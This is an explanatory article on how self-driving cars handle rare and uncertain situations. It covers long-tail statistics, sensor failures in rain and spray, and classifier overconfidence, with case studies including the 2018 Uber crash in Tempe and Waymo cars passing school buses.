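# Rare Driving Situations and Caution Under Uncertainty in Self-Driving Cars

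## What is a rare driving situation, and why should a car slow down for one?

A self-driving car is a car that software can steer, accelerate and brake, with or without a human driver supervising. The software learns mostly from recordings of ordinary driving. But a car that is driven for long enough will encounter hail, which whitens the asphalt, blurs the view and increases stopping distances. In another storm, a frightened animal will run across the road, perhaps one of a kind that does not appear in the recordings. A human driver who has never experienced either event usually slows down first, which gives them more time to work out what is happening.

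In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, gives an example from his own driving. He saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, with room to drive between them. Something about the scene felt risky, so he slowed down. When he looked more closely, he realised that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin for him to see. His car would have snagged the leash. He avoided it because he noticed that the scene was odd and slowed down before he could explain why.

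*Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (Engström, Wei and colleagues, 2023), a study from the robotaxi company Waymo and two universities, models a driver who weighs progress against caution. The simulated car approaches an object that may hide a pedestrian, on a road with a speed limit of 10 metres per second. If the driver puts the chance of a pedestrian at 20%, the car slows until the view opens up and then accelerates again. If the driver is certain that nobody is there, the car holds its speed, although the true chance is still 20%. Engström and colleagues liken this falsely certain driver to a novice or drunk driver. Given room to move sideways, the doubtful driver also drifts to the left to see around the object sooner, and finds out whether a pedestrian is there after about two seconds instead of three. The simulations show only what follows from their assumptions, but the doubtful and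 certain drivers have the same preferences, so only the doubt makes the car slow down.

### How the software drives

Engineers have traditionally built the software as a chain of modules (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*). The car collects readings from cameras, radar, satellite positioning and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It compares these readings with a stored map to find its own position. *Perception* then identifies objects, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead, as well as lanes and free space. *Prediction* forecasts where the cyclist and other road users will go over the next several seconds; the cyclist may, for example, swing out around a parked van. The *planner* chooses a path and a speed that leave room for this, and a controller converts the path into commands for the steering, throttle and brakes.

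Each module passes only a summary to the next one. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, count this among the design's weaknesses, because the planner may get delayed or coarse information when the original sensor readings contained better information. The alternative is an *end-to-end model*, a single learned model that maps sensor input directly to a driving path. The earliest ones mapped a camera image directly to a steering command. Guan and colleagues note that recent ones often keep an internal map or a list of objects, but these parts are trained to improve the final path.

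End-to-end systems have fewer components than modular ones, but *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) identifies lack of interpretability as their main drawback. This matters for caution because an engineer can inspect a modular system's perception output and find a low-confidence classification, while an end-to-end model may have no comparable intermediate output to inspect.

Both designs learn from examples and inherit the gaps in them. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a first stage of end-to-end training in which the model learns to predict how human drivers used the wheel and pedals. The resulting model drives well in common scenes but poorly in rare ones, partly because examples of rare scenes are sparse or absent and partly because people react inconsistently to strange events. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect a second stage, which concentrates on rare scenes from the fleet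 and from simulation, to make up much of the shortfall.

### Who must cope, and where

How much a gap in training matters depends on who is responsible for the driving. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, distinguishes these responsibilities in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), using a scale of automation from Level 1 to Level 5. A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but it only assists the driver, who must remain "fully and continuously engaged". At Level 3, the car does all the driving in some circumstances, and the human must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4, the people inside are passengers as long as the car stays within the limited conditions it is designed for, and Level 5 removes those limits.

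In a Level 2 car, the driver is formally responsible for handling the hailstorm. A driverless car has to handle it on its own. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. The regulations don't cover assisted driving systems, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (CTV News).

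A Level 4 car is limited to an *operational design domain*, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times in which the system is approved to drive. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft UN rules by the law firm Sidley, lists what a manufacturer must describe, including geographic limits, road type, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. A narrow domain rules out some rare situations, such as snowstorms for a system approved only for freeways on clear days, but it doesn't rule out all of them.

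But hail can start in the middle of a trip, and a deer can run onto a freeway on a clear day. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, calls such settings open worlds because a system will meet new things there even while it stays inside its domain. The report adds that a car may have to tell whether it has left its domain using the same fallible vision that it uses for everything else.

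### The long tail, edge cases and unfamiliar data

Driving has what engineers call a *long tail* of situations that are each rare but so numerous that together they are common enough to matter. The name comes from a graph of how often each situation occurs, which falls steeply after the everyday ones and then stays low and flat for a long way. To see why the tail is a problem, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, and each occurs once in ten million miles. A car will then meet one of them about every thousand miles, but a fleet that has recorded a million miles will still have missed about nine-tenths of the kinds.

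Koopman makes a similar point with Powerball, a US lottery. Anyone who tried to learn its payouts from a million tickets would be unlikely to see the grand prize, the outcome people care about most. A severe crash is also a rare outcome that matters a great deal. He roughly estimates that the chance of dying in a crash over one mile of driving is the same as the chance of winning the grand prize with three tickets, or about one in 97 million.

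The term *edge case* causes more confusion because in ordinary speech it suggests something very unusual, and companies have sometimes used it after an embarrassing incident. Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing from or under-represented in a system's training data, however common it seems to people. High-visibility vests are an edge case for a system whose training routes avoided roadworks. His team found an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones, conditions in which such clothing is common.

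A model can handle a situation badly even when its training data includes a few examples of it. Learning methods usually minimise the average error, and as the National Academies committee explains, they tend to gain accuracy on common cases by making more mistakes on uncommon ones.

A related term, *out-of-distribution*, describes input unlike the data on which a model was trained. Koopman explains it with a picture in which each training example is a dot, and the dots from dry days and wet days form separate clusters. Point A lies in the gap between them. It might be a road that is still damp after rain but has no puddles. The training data doesn't determine how to treat such a road, so the model may arbitrarily handle it as fully dry or fully wet. Point B lies far outside both clusters. It might be a frozen road, or a flooded one like those that have already trapped robotaxis, and the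 model has no basis for responding to it. The picture is only an aid to intuition, since real driving data has far more than two dimensions. But it suggests that B, though dangerous, may be easier to flag than A, which has familiar data on either side.

The picture also makes the problem look a little easier than it is, because it treats novelty as distance from known things. An edge case can consist entirely of known things in a new combination. Koopman's example has a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If the person is a road worker holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A perception system could label all three objects correctly in both scenes and the car could still do the wrong thing.

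### Two kinds of doubt

Slowing down is a sensible response to uncertainty, which can have different causes. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of knowledge, so more relevant data would reduce it. For example, a model trained without any examples of kangaroos cannot predict how one in the road will move, and recordings of kangaroos would help. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance or noise in the situation, and more training data would not remove it. For example, a parked van may have a child behind it. A million more recordings of parked vans would improve the estimate of how often a child is there, but would not show whether there is one behind this van.

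The van example is a problem for one of Koopman's stronger claims. He holds that any mistake by a self-driving car, unless caused by an equipment fault, means by definition that the car has met an edge case. This seems to stretch a useful definition too far, because a car with ample training on vans and children can estimate the risk correctly, choose a sensible speed and still have an accident through bad luck. Koopman could reply that better training would have led the car to choose a lower speed, but he could say that about any accident, so no accident could count as evidence against his claim.

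A better view can reveal what is behind the van, which more training cannot do, so the driver modelled by Engström and colleagues edges sideways. The benefit of approaching the kangaroo slowly is less clear, because the car gathers more pictures of something it still cannot interpret. However, the car does gain a shorter stopping distance, more time to observe how the animal is moving, and perhaps time for someone to help remotely.

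### The proposal

In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, an article on the National Academies committee's work, Frueh (2025) writes that a learned component should be able to signal when its uncertainty is high. The car should then slow down, take more pictures and gather more data.

This assumes that the components will never be good enough by themselves. The National Academies committee compared the 97% accuracy of the best image classifier on a standard test with the error rate that engineers commonly demand of a safety-critical system, one in a billion. The comparison is loose, since mislabelling a photograph is very different from causing a crash, but no plausible improvement in the classifier would close a gap of that size. The rest of the system has to compensate for the classifier's errors, and it can do so only if it has some indication of when the classifier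 is likely to be wrong.

The committee considers a case in which the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may let the system recognise the object. At night, the car could also turn up its headlights. If the object is of an unknown kind and looks capable of moving, the car should keep well clear of it. Approaching slowly limits the damage if the worst guess is right, and lets the car collect evidence that could rule that guess out.

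A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows the danger of failing to adjust a car's driving when its perception system is uncertain. According to the National Academies committee, the perception system of an Uber test vehicle switched between classifying a pedestrian with a bicycle as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and the braking came late. The switching was a sign of uncertainty and so, by the committee's principle, a reason to slow down before the classification settled.

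Rare events are also a concern in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), an early agenda for the field, lists robustness to rare events among its open problems, with self-driving cars as the leading example. It also uses the example of a stop sign, which may be tilted or half hidden. A driver should sometimes ignore the sign, as when it is printed on a shirt or a traffic officer is holding it upside down. By 2021, enormous amounts of driving data had not made models robust to such scenes, and Hendrycks and colleagues expected AI systems to face harder environments than the road in the future.

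Their agenda treated getting models to convey the limits of their own competence as a separate problem. Models were often overconfident, and the harder task was getting reliable confidence estimates on data unlike the training data, which is where a car would need them. Five years later, Janssen, Braat and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness in networks that plan a car's path in *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World*. When faced with something new, these networks may rely on irrelevant features of the scene and produce a confident, wrong answer, which gives the car no signal to slow down.

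## How does a rare situation defeat perception and planning?

A rare situation can cause problems at any stage from the sensors to the planner, and each stage depends on the output of the one before it. In a hailstorm, the problems begin with the sensors, before any learned model processes their data.

### Sensors in rain, hail and spray

Water affects each kind of sensor differently. Drops in the air scatter light and reduce the contrast of a camera image, and drops on the lens distort it. Lidar times the reflections of its laser pulses. A raindrop may deflect a pulse, so that nothing returns from the car ahead, or reflect it straight back, so that the lidar records a point where there is only water. Current automotive radars work at about 77 gigahertz, where radio waves are about 4 millimetres long. Large raindrops are close to that size and weaken the waves considerably.

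Britain's National Physical Laboratory and its weather service, the Met Office, measured these effects outdoors for *Impact of UK Weather on Autonomous Vehicle Radar, LiDAR and Camera Vision* (Smith, Dudley and colleagues, 2026). They aimed radars, lidars and cameras at fixed targets up to 250 metres away and ran them from January 2022 to March 2024. On one October morning, a burst of rain with some hail exceeded 100 millimetres per hour, about as heavy as rain gets in the UK. The radar echo from a target 175 metres away fell by 20 decibels, to a hundredth of its usual strength, and almost disappeared. Moving the target roughly three times as far away would have weakened the echo by the same amount, because radar echoes fade with the fourth power of distance.

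Because of the hail, the measurement doesn't isolate the effect of rain. It is still useful because most outdoor studies of radar in rain, snow and hail date from before 2000 and used much lower frequencies than today's car radars do.

Later that day, in rain of less than 7 millimetres per hour, the camera's image at times lost more sharpness than it had in the downpour, after drops had formed on the window of its housing. All three kinds of sensor also took a while to recover after the heavy rain, probably because the windows and targets were still wet. This makes it hard to set a simple weather limit for a self-driving car. Smith and colleagues had five instruments on one site, but their measurements of the rain rate could still be uncertain by about 20 millimetres per hour, and the rate didn't reliably predict how well a sensor worked. They conclude that the car needs a way to detect when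 its own sensors are impaired.

A wet camera lens can make pedestrians much harder to detect. Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026), in *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, ran a pedestrian detector on images from a car-mounted camera. The detector found the pedestrian in every frame in dry weather but in only 8.3% of frames in rain. Blowing air across the lens raised the figure to 41.6%. The test used one camera, a lightweight detector and 100 seconds of recording per condition, so the percentages would not carry over to a robotaxi with many cameras and other sensors.

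A shorter range of vision is most dangerous when the software doesn't allow for it. Smith and colleagues give the example of a camera whose range falls from 100 metres to 20 in heavy rain. The car must not conclude that the road beyond 20 metres is empty just because it has detected nothing there. At 45 mph, it would cover those 20 metres in one second.

Lidar also loses range, even in light rain. According to *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, a review of the field, rain of 2 millimetres per hour can cut lidar visibility from 2 kilometres to 1.2. This loss matters less for the lidar in the British tests, which had a range of only 220 metres to begin with. Dense mist is a more serious problem. In the experiments for *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024), sprayed water reduced the number of lidar points on the front of a car from 757 to about 300, a loss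 of 57% to 63%.

Smith and colleagues found, however, that in natural rain their targets returned weaker reflections but slightly more points, perhaps because water on the targets scattered the light. A car therefore can't judge the condition of its lidar just by counting points.

Spray from other vehicles can interfere with sensors much as bad weather does. *SemanticSpray++* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2024) provides labels for recordings from a test car that followed a car or a van along a wet airstrip at 50 to 130 kilometres per hour. At higher speeds there was more spray, and fewer lidar points landed on the vehicle in front. Spray also produced false detections, and the camera images were affected by blur, passing wiper blades and sunlight glaring off the wet surface. Glare has also figured in crashes of Tesla cars.

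Ordinary differences can make a situation unfamiliar to a detector. In the same study, a common lidar detector trained on city driving scored only 13 out of 100 at finding the van in spray, on a measure that penalises both missed objects and false ones. Piroli and colleagues then trained it further on spray-free recordings from the same test car, and its score in the spray rose to 72. Much of the original failure must have come from differences such as where the lidar sat on the car, and not from the water.

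False detections also cause problems. In *Toward Robust LiDAR based 3D Object Detection via Density-Aware Adaptive Thresholding* (2024), researchers in South Korea tested a lidar detector on recordings from real roads. It reported nonexistent vehicles in heavy rain and vehicles floating in the air in thick fog. In clear weather it mistook roadside bushes for vehicles moving into the car's lane, and during live autonomous driving such errors made the car stop suddenly. The planner responded reasonably to the detections it received, but a driver following close behind would have had no reason to expect the stop.

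Laboratory tests may understate the effects of rain, because artificial rain can be lighter than the rate set on the equipment. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) cites measurements at a test site where settings of 10, 25 and 50 millimetres per hour delivered about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2. A sensor that passed at the highest setting would have been tested in rain only about three-fifths as heavy as that setting.

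### Forced into a known category

Now suppose that the weather is clear and the camera delivers a sharp image of a kangaroo. Recognition can still fail, because a standard classifier has to choose from a fixed list of categories. It gives each category a score and then converts the scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

confidence in a category = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all categories

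Here e is a constant, about 2.718. If the categories are car, cyclist and pedestrian, and the kangaroo's image produces scores of 6, 1 and 0, then e raised to those scores is about 403.4, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 407.1, gives 99.1% for car, 0.7% for cyclist and 0.2% for pedestrian.

The formula makes the percentages add up to 100, which leaves no room for "none of these". The 99% means only that the image scored much higher as a car than as a cyclist or a pedestrian. The formula depends only on the gaps between scores. Scores of −4, −9 and −10 have the same gaps, so they also give 99.1%, although an engineer might reasonably take such low scores as a sign that the image matches nothing on the list.

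A classifier's confidence often doesn't fade as the input gets stranger. Training teaches the classifier where the boundaries between categories lie, but little about how far the known examples extend. In Koopman's picture of dots, the boundary between the dry and wet clusters continues into the empty space beyond them, and a point like B, far from both clusters, may lie deep on one side of it. In many common networks, the gaps between scores keep growing as the input moves further out in one direction. If the kangaroo's scores doubled to 12, 2 and 0, confidence in "car" would rise to 99.995%, even though the image had become less like any car in the training data. So a method that measures distance from known examples may easily flag B, but the classifier's own confidence may not show that B is unusual.

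The usual training method also encourages large gaps between scores, because it keeps rewarding the network for raising the correct category's score further above the others even after the network has the right answer. If the training data contains no kangaroos, nothing penalises the network for labelling one with high confidence.

Piroli and colleagues note that modern detectors tend to assign unknown objects to one of their training categories, often with high confidence. For example, a detector may label an animal as a pedestrian. Because this confidence can be misleading, Corbière (2022) develops other measures of uncertainty in *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*.

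The harm a wrong label does depends on the label. A car that mistakes a kangaroo for a pedestrian will probably give it plenty of room, but may predict that it will move at walking pace. If the car mistakes the kangaroo for a parked vehicle, it may predict no movement at all. Koopman describes a more worrying possibility, in which a system that has never encountered people in yellow raincoats classifies anything yellow as a road sign. A detector may also dismiss an unfamiliar object as background, so that the planner receives no information about it.

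Engineers can add an "other" category for objects that fit nowhere else, so that the classifier doesn't have to assign a wrong label. The rest of the software still has to predict how an object labeled "other" will move.

### Misjudged animals

A car can also detect an animal but get its position wrong. In 2017, Volvo was testing its large-animal detection system in Australia and found that it misjudged the distance to kangaroos. ITS International reported that the system used the ground as a reference point to estimate an animal's distance. A kangaroo in mid-hop appeared further away than it was, then closer again when it landed.

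Suppose a camera is 1.4 metres above the road and a kangaroo is 20 metres away. The software estimates the distance by finding the animal's feet in the image and assuming they touch the road. If the feet are 0.7 metres above the road, the line of sight through them reaches the road 40 metres from the camera. The estimated distance doubles and then halves again within one hop. Software that calculates speed from these positions would show the animal moving rapidly away from the car and then back towards it.

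Volvo had developed the system in Sweden, using moose. The Drive explained that the tests there had hidden the weakness because a moose stays fairly level as it moves. The method assumed that animals keep their feet near the ground, and more recordings of moose would not have exposed that assumption. Kangaroos were an edge case only because of where Volvo had tested the system. In Australia, they account for 80% of animal collisions, according to a motoring association cited by ITS International.

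A self-driving car can also hit an animal that it has correctly recognised. In May 2023, a Waymo car in San Francisco killed a dog that had run out from behind a parked car. Waymo stated that its software had correctly recognised the dog, according to CarSifu's *Self-driving car from Google's Waymo company runs over dog* (2023). Three years later, according to a crash report filed with NHTSA, a Waymo car in Burlingame, California, hit a deer at 48 mph after the deer ran into its lane. At that speed, a car that brakes hard and immediately still needs about 33 metres to stop, so it can hit an animal that appears closer than that even if its software identifies the animal perfectly.

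### The changing labels in Tempe

One purpose of tracking is to help the software recover quickly from a single wrong label. Tracking links detections of the same object over time and works out its speed and direction. In the wet-road recordings, Piroli and colleagues found that tracking substantially improved camera detection. In the fatal crash in Tempe in March 2018, tracking failed because the software repeatedly discarded its record of earlier detections.

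The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. It was travelling at about 45 mph at night, with one operator on board, when a woman pushing a bicycle walked across the road ahead, where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data. The sensors reported no faults, and the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact.

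| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
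| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and a goal that went with its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally have the goal of continuing along it. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It then treated the woman as a new object and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would move in the direction of traffic. She was walking across the road the whole time, but the software did not predict that she would enter the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

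The label "other" was no safer, because the software assigned no goal to objects in that category, treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. The label "pedestrian" might have helped. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from their observed movement if it kept recognising them as pedestrians. It never labelled the woman a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times by then, and people cross roads that way every day, so this was an edge case only in Koopman's sense.

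The wrong prediction led to a bad plan. At 1.5 seconds before impact, with the woman partly in its lane, the car planned to steer around her to the right. That would have worked for a stationary object, but she was walking from left to right. Three-tenths of a second later, the plan was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency.

It then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company was concerned that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the second had passed, the software calculated that it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. Its design did not allow it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned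 a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Even without the delay, the software would have braked too gently. Its maximum deceleration was 7 metres per second squared, but it could increase deceleration by only 5 metres per second squared each second. It would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, but it had only 1.2 seconds.

The operator also contributed to the crash. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement with that braking active, and the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph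 in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done less well.

By 4.2 seconds before impact, the car's label for the woman had already changed twice. The car could have responded by slowing down, even without knowing what she was. If it had braked gently, at 2 metres per second squared, from 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was 74 metres away, it would have reached the crossing point roughly a second later than it did, at about 23 mph instead of 39. A person walks about 1.4 metres in a second, which might have been enough for the woman to get clear. If not, the car would have been much easier to stop.

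Labels may flicker for harmless objects too, and a car that slowed down every time would be annoying and sometimes dangerous to follow. This concern led Uber to suppress braking in the first place. How often a car would slow needlessly depends on the system, and a false alarm does much less harm if the car brakes gently than if it makes an emergency stop. After the crash, Uber removed the braking delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash, and quadrupled the rate at which braking could build up. It told the NTSB that false emergency stops had not increased. That is somewhat reassuring, but Uber was then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, which is a weak test of whether the same settings would work at 45 mph.

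Uber also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. The company replayed the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version and reported that the new software recognised the pedestrian at about 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so it shows that they had fixed this failure but not whether they had fixed similar ones.

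The crash involved a 2018 prototype, which doesn't show how current robotaxis behave. But the underlying problem remains, and an end-to-end model may have just as much uncertainty about what is in the road, with no changing label to reveal it.

### Scenes that the car perceives correctly

In Tempe, the planner had bad predictions. A planner can also receive an accurate description of the scene and still do the wrong thing, as with Koopman's road worker holding a stop sign. If the planner applies the rule for ordinary junctions, the car will stop correctly and then drive into the roadworks while the worker is still showing the stop sign.

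A list of objects doesn't show whether the pole is fixed in the ground. Koopman suggests other clues, but they are unreliable. The worker will probably be wearing a high-visibility vest, but a pedestrian might be too. The roadworks may be out of sight around a corner. A detailed, up-to-date map could show that there is no permanent sign at that spot, but the car may not have such a map.

An end-to-end model could in principle use all these clues, since no module has reduced the scene to a list of objects. But it learns from examples of human driving, in which drivers who stop at a stop sign usually drive on a few seconds later. If few of the examples involve a hand-held sign, the model may learn that a short stop is nearly always right. The car would then appear to be driving correctly until it moved off.

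Small changes around a school can reverse the correct response in the same way. Koopman notes that a car should stay stopped while a crossing guard holds out a stop paddle, but may disregard the paddle when it hangs loosely from the guard's hand. It should obey the sign on the side of a school bus only when the sign is extended. In all these cases, recognising the sign is easier than judging whether it applies.

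Other failures come from the planner's priorities. Most planners balance safety against progress and a smooth ride, and engineers set that balance for ordinary driving, or a model learns it from ordinary driving. Uber's preference for avoiding needless hard braking would have made many trips more comfortable, but it became dangerous when hard braking was the right response. A planner that gives too much weight to following its route may have similar trouble when a road is closed, as Waymo's cars have had on freeways.

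A planner also relies on assumptions about its own car. Koopman points out that spilled oil or sand can make even a dry road slippery. In a hailstorm, the perception system might correctly detect every vehicle ahead while the planner still assumes normal grip. At 20 metres per second, a car that can brake at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 29 metres. If ice reduced its braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car would need 100 metres, and a planner that had not adjusted for the ice would begin braking about 70 metres too late.

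## Can more data, simulation or reasoning models remove the problem?

More data, better simulators and models that reason about a scene should all reduce the number of situations a self-driving car can't handle, but none of them seems able to remove the problem entirely.

### How quickly the surprises run out

The earlier example had 10,000 kinds of odd event. Suppose instead, again for illustration, that there are a million kinds and that each occurs once in 100 million miles. A car will meet one of them every 100 miles on average. A company that has recorded ten million miles of driving will have about 100,000 such events in its data but will still have missed about nine-tenths of the kinds.

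A real company doesn't know how many kinds exist. It can still estimate how often new ones will turn up, using a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of events seen

If a fleet has logged 200 strange events, and 60 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next will be of a new kind is about 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. This is because the next event on the road is much like one picked at random from the log and compared with the other 199, and 60 of the 200 have no match. In the example with a million kinds, about 90,500 of the 100,000 events would be the only one of their kind, so the estimate is 90.5%, which agrees with the true figure.

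The estimate depends on what engineers count as the same kind of event. If they treat a dog on a leash and a loose dog as different kinds, they will have more kinds seen only once and a higher estimate. It is also reliable only if future driving resembles past driving, so a log from Phoenix is a poor basis for estimating what a car will meet in its first winter in Denver. The estimate also leaves out any event that nobody noticed.

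How much a bigger fleet helps depends on the shape of the tail. The table compares two invented tails. In the first, from the example above, all kinds of situation are equally rare. The second is uneven and has four groups: 1,000 kinds that each occur once in a million miles, 10,000 that each occur once in ten million, 100,000 once in 100 million, and a million once in a billion.

| Miles recorded | Miles between new surprises, equal tail | Miles between new surprises, uneven tail |
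|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 250 |
| 10 million | 110 | 440 |
| 100 million | 270 | 790 |
| 1 billion | 2.2 million | 2,700 |

A billion miles of recording would capture nearly every situation in the equal tail. With the uneven tail, cars would still meet something new every 2,700 miles, and each tenfold increase in recording would bring only a modest improvement. In October 2025, NHTSA said Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week. At that rate, a billion miles would take almost ten years, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

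There is still a good case for large fleets. The first miles reveal the most common of the rare situations, which cause the most trouble, and a software update can pass what one car learns to every other car. The arithmetic also assumes that each kind of situation must be learned separately, but a model that has learned about dogs, deer and horses may respond well to a llama the first time it encounters one.

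Koopman doubts that this is enough. He argues that when the tail is heavy, finding and fixing surprises one at a time hardly changes how often they occur. In the example with a million kinds of surprise, a team that fixed 1,000 of them would lower the overall rate by 0.1%. New kinds also keep appearing, as electric scooters did. Nobody has measured the real tail well enough to settle the matter, and much depends on how far models generalise from one kind to another. But Koopman's conclusion requires only that models sometimes fail to generalise, as they could with his road worker holding a stop sign.

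### Looking for rare scenes in the recordings

A fleet's recordings are useful for training only if engineers can find the rare scenes in them. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo did this for a public collection of difficult scenes. Waymo sorted driving logs into 11 categories, such as construction zones, vehicles cutting in, and debris or animals on the road, then searched each category with hand-written rules and a model that interprets images and text. In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of logs, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, leaving 0.03% of the original driving.

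The published collection has 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each, less than a day of driving in total. The scenes include a flock of birds in the road and a falling scooter. Such scenes often have more than one sensible response, so for each clip in one part of the collection, experts scored three possible paths from 0 to 10.

A share of 0.03% is about one mile in 3,000, so a fleet that drives two million miles a week will cover roughly 600 miles of such scenes every week. These scenes are at the common end of the long tail. An event that happens once in 100 million miles would probably not appear in the 6.4 million miles. The search rules also relied on labels that Waymo's software had already produced for objects and their movements, so they could not match an object that the software had missed entirely.

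*SearchAD* (2026) pools 423,798 images from eleven existing driving datasets to test how well software can retrieve every image of a rare category from a description in words or an example picture. Better retrieval would let a company find all its recordings of horse-drawn carts in minutes, but someone would still have to think of searching for them.

The largest of the three collections is *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the self-driving company Motional. It has 20,000 clips from four US cities, totaling about 105 hours. A commercial AI model rated the difficulty of each scene from 1 to 10 based on the front-camera video. Human experts then reviewed the scenes rated 5 or higher and confirmed about 82% of them as long-tail scenes. Huang and colleagues included something unusual only if it had changed how the car drove, for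 example by making it brake or change lanes. This rule excludes harmless oddities, but it could also exclude a hazard that the car should have reacted to but didn't.

Training on rare scenes helps. Huang and colleagues trained one version of a planning model on their own clips of difficult scenes and another on NAVSIM, an older collection of mostly routine driving. When tested on their difficult scenes, the first version scored 65.0 out of 100 and the second scored 52.6, though some of the difference may come from the cameras and other details of the two collections. Specialising in difficult scenes may also weaken performance on routine driving. A version trained on the difficult scenes, with extra explanations, scored 72.7 on NAVSIM's own test, compared with 82.0 for a model trained on NAVSIM.

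### School buses

Engineers can struggle to fix how a car handles a situation even when they know about it and have plenty of recordings of it. In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo gave its explanation in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that kept cars from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted the intentions of other road users. After that change, the software sometimes misclassified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved the car out of the way. This could happen even if the perception system labelled the bus correctly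 throughout. The failure came from combining the old feature with the new prediction method in an update meant to improve the software.

Waymo recorded the first known case on 22 September, identified the cause in October and updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions connected with the fault.

According to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*, a lawyer for the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote on 20 November that five violations had occurred since Waymo's letter of 5 November, though some of those cars may not yet have had the update. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating while children travel to and from school. Waymo refused, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported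 that the company believed its fixes were sufficient.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars to test with them. It would be hard to collect relevant data more directly. But there were more violations in January. Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses* reports that on 19 January a Waymo car passed a bus with its stop arm out while children waited to cross, and that there had been at least 24 violations in Austin since the start of the school year.

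At least one of the January cases had a different immediate cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. It asked a remote helper whether the bus's signals were active, received the wrong answer and drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so the scene would have given five bad examples to a model that learns by copying human drivers.

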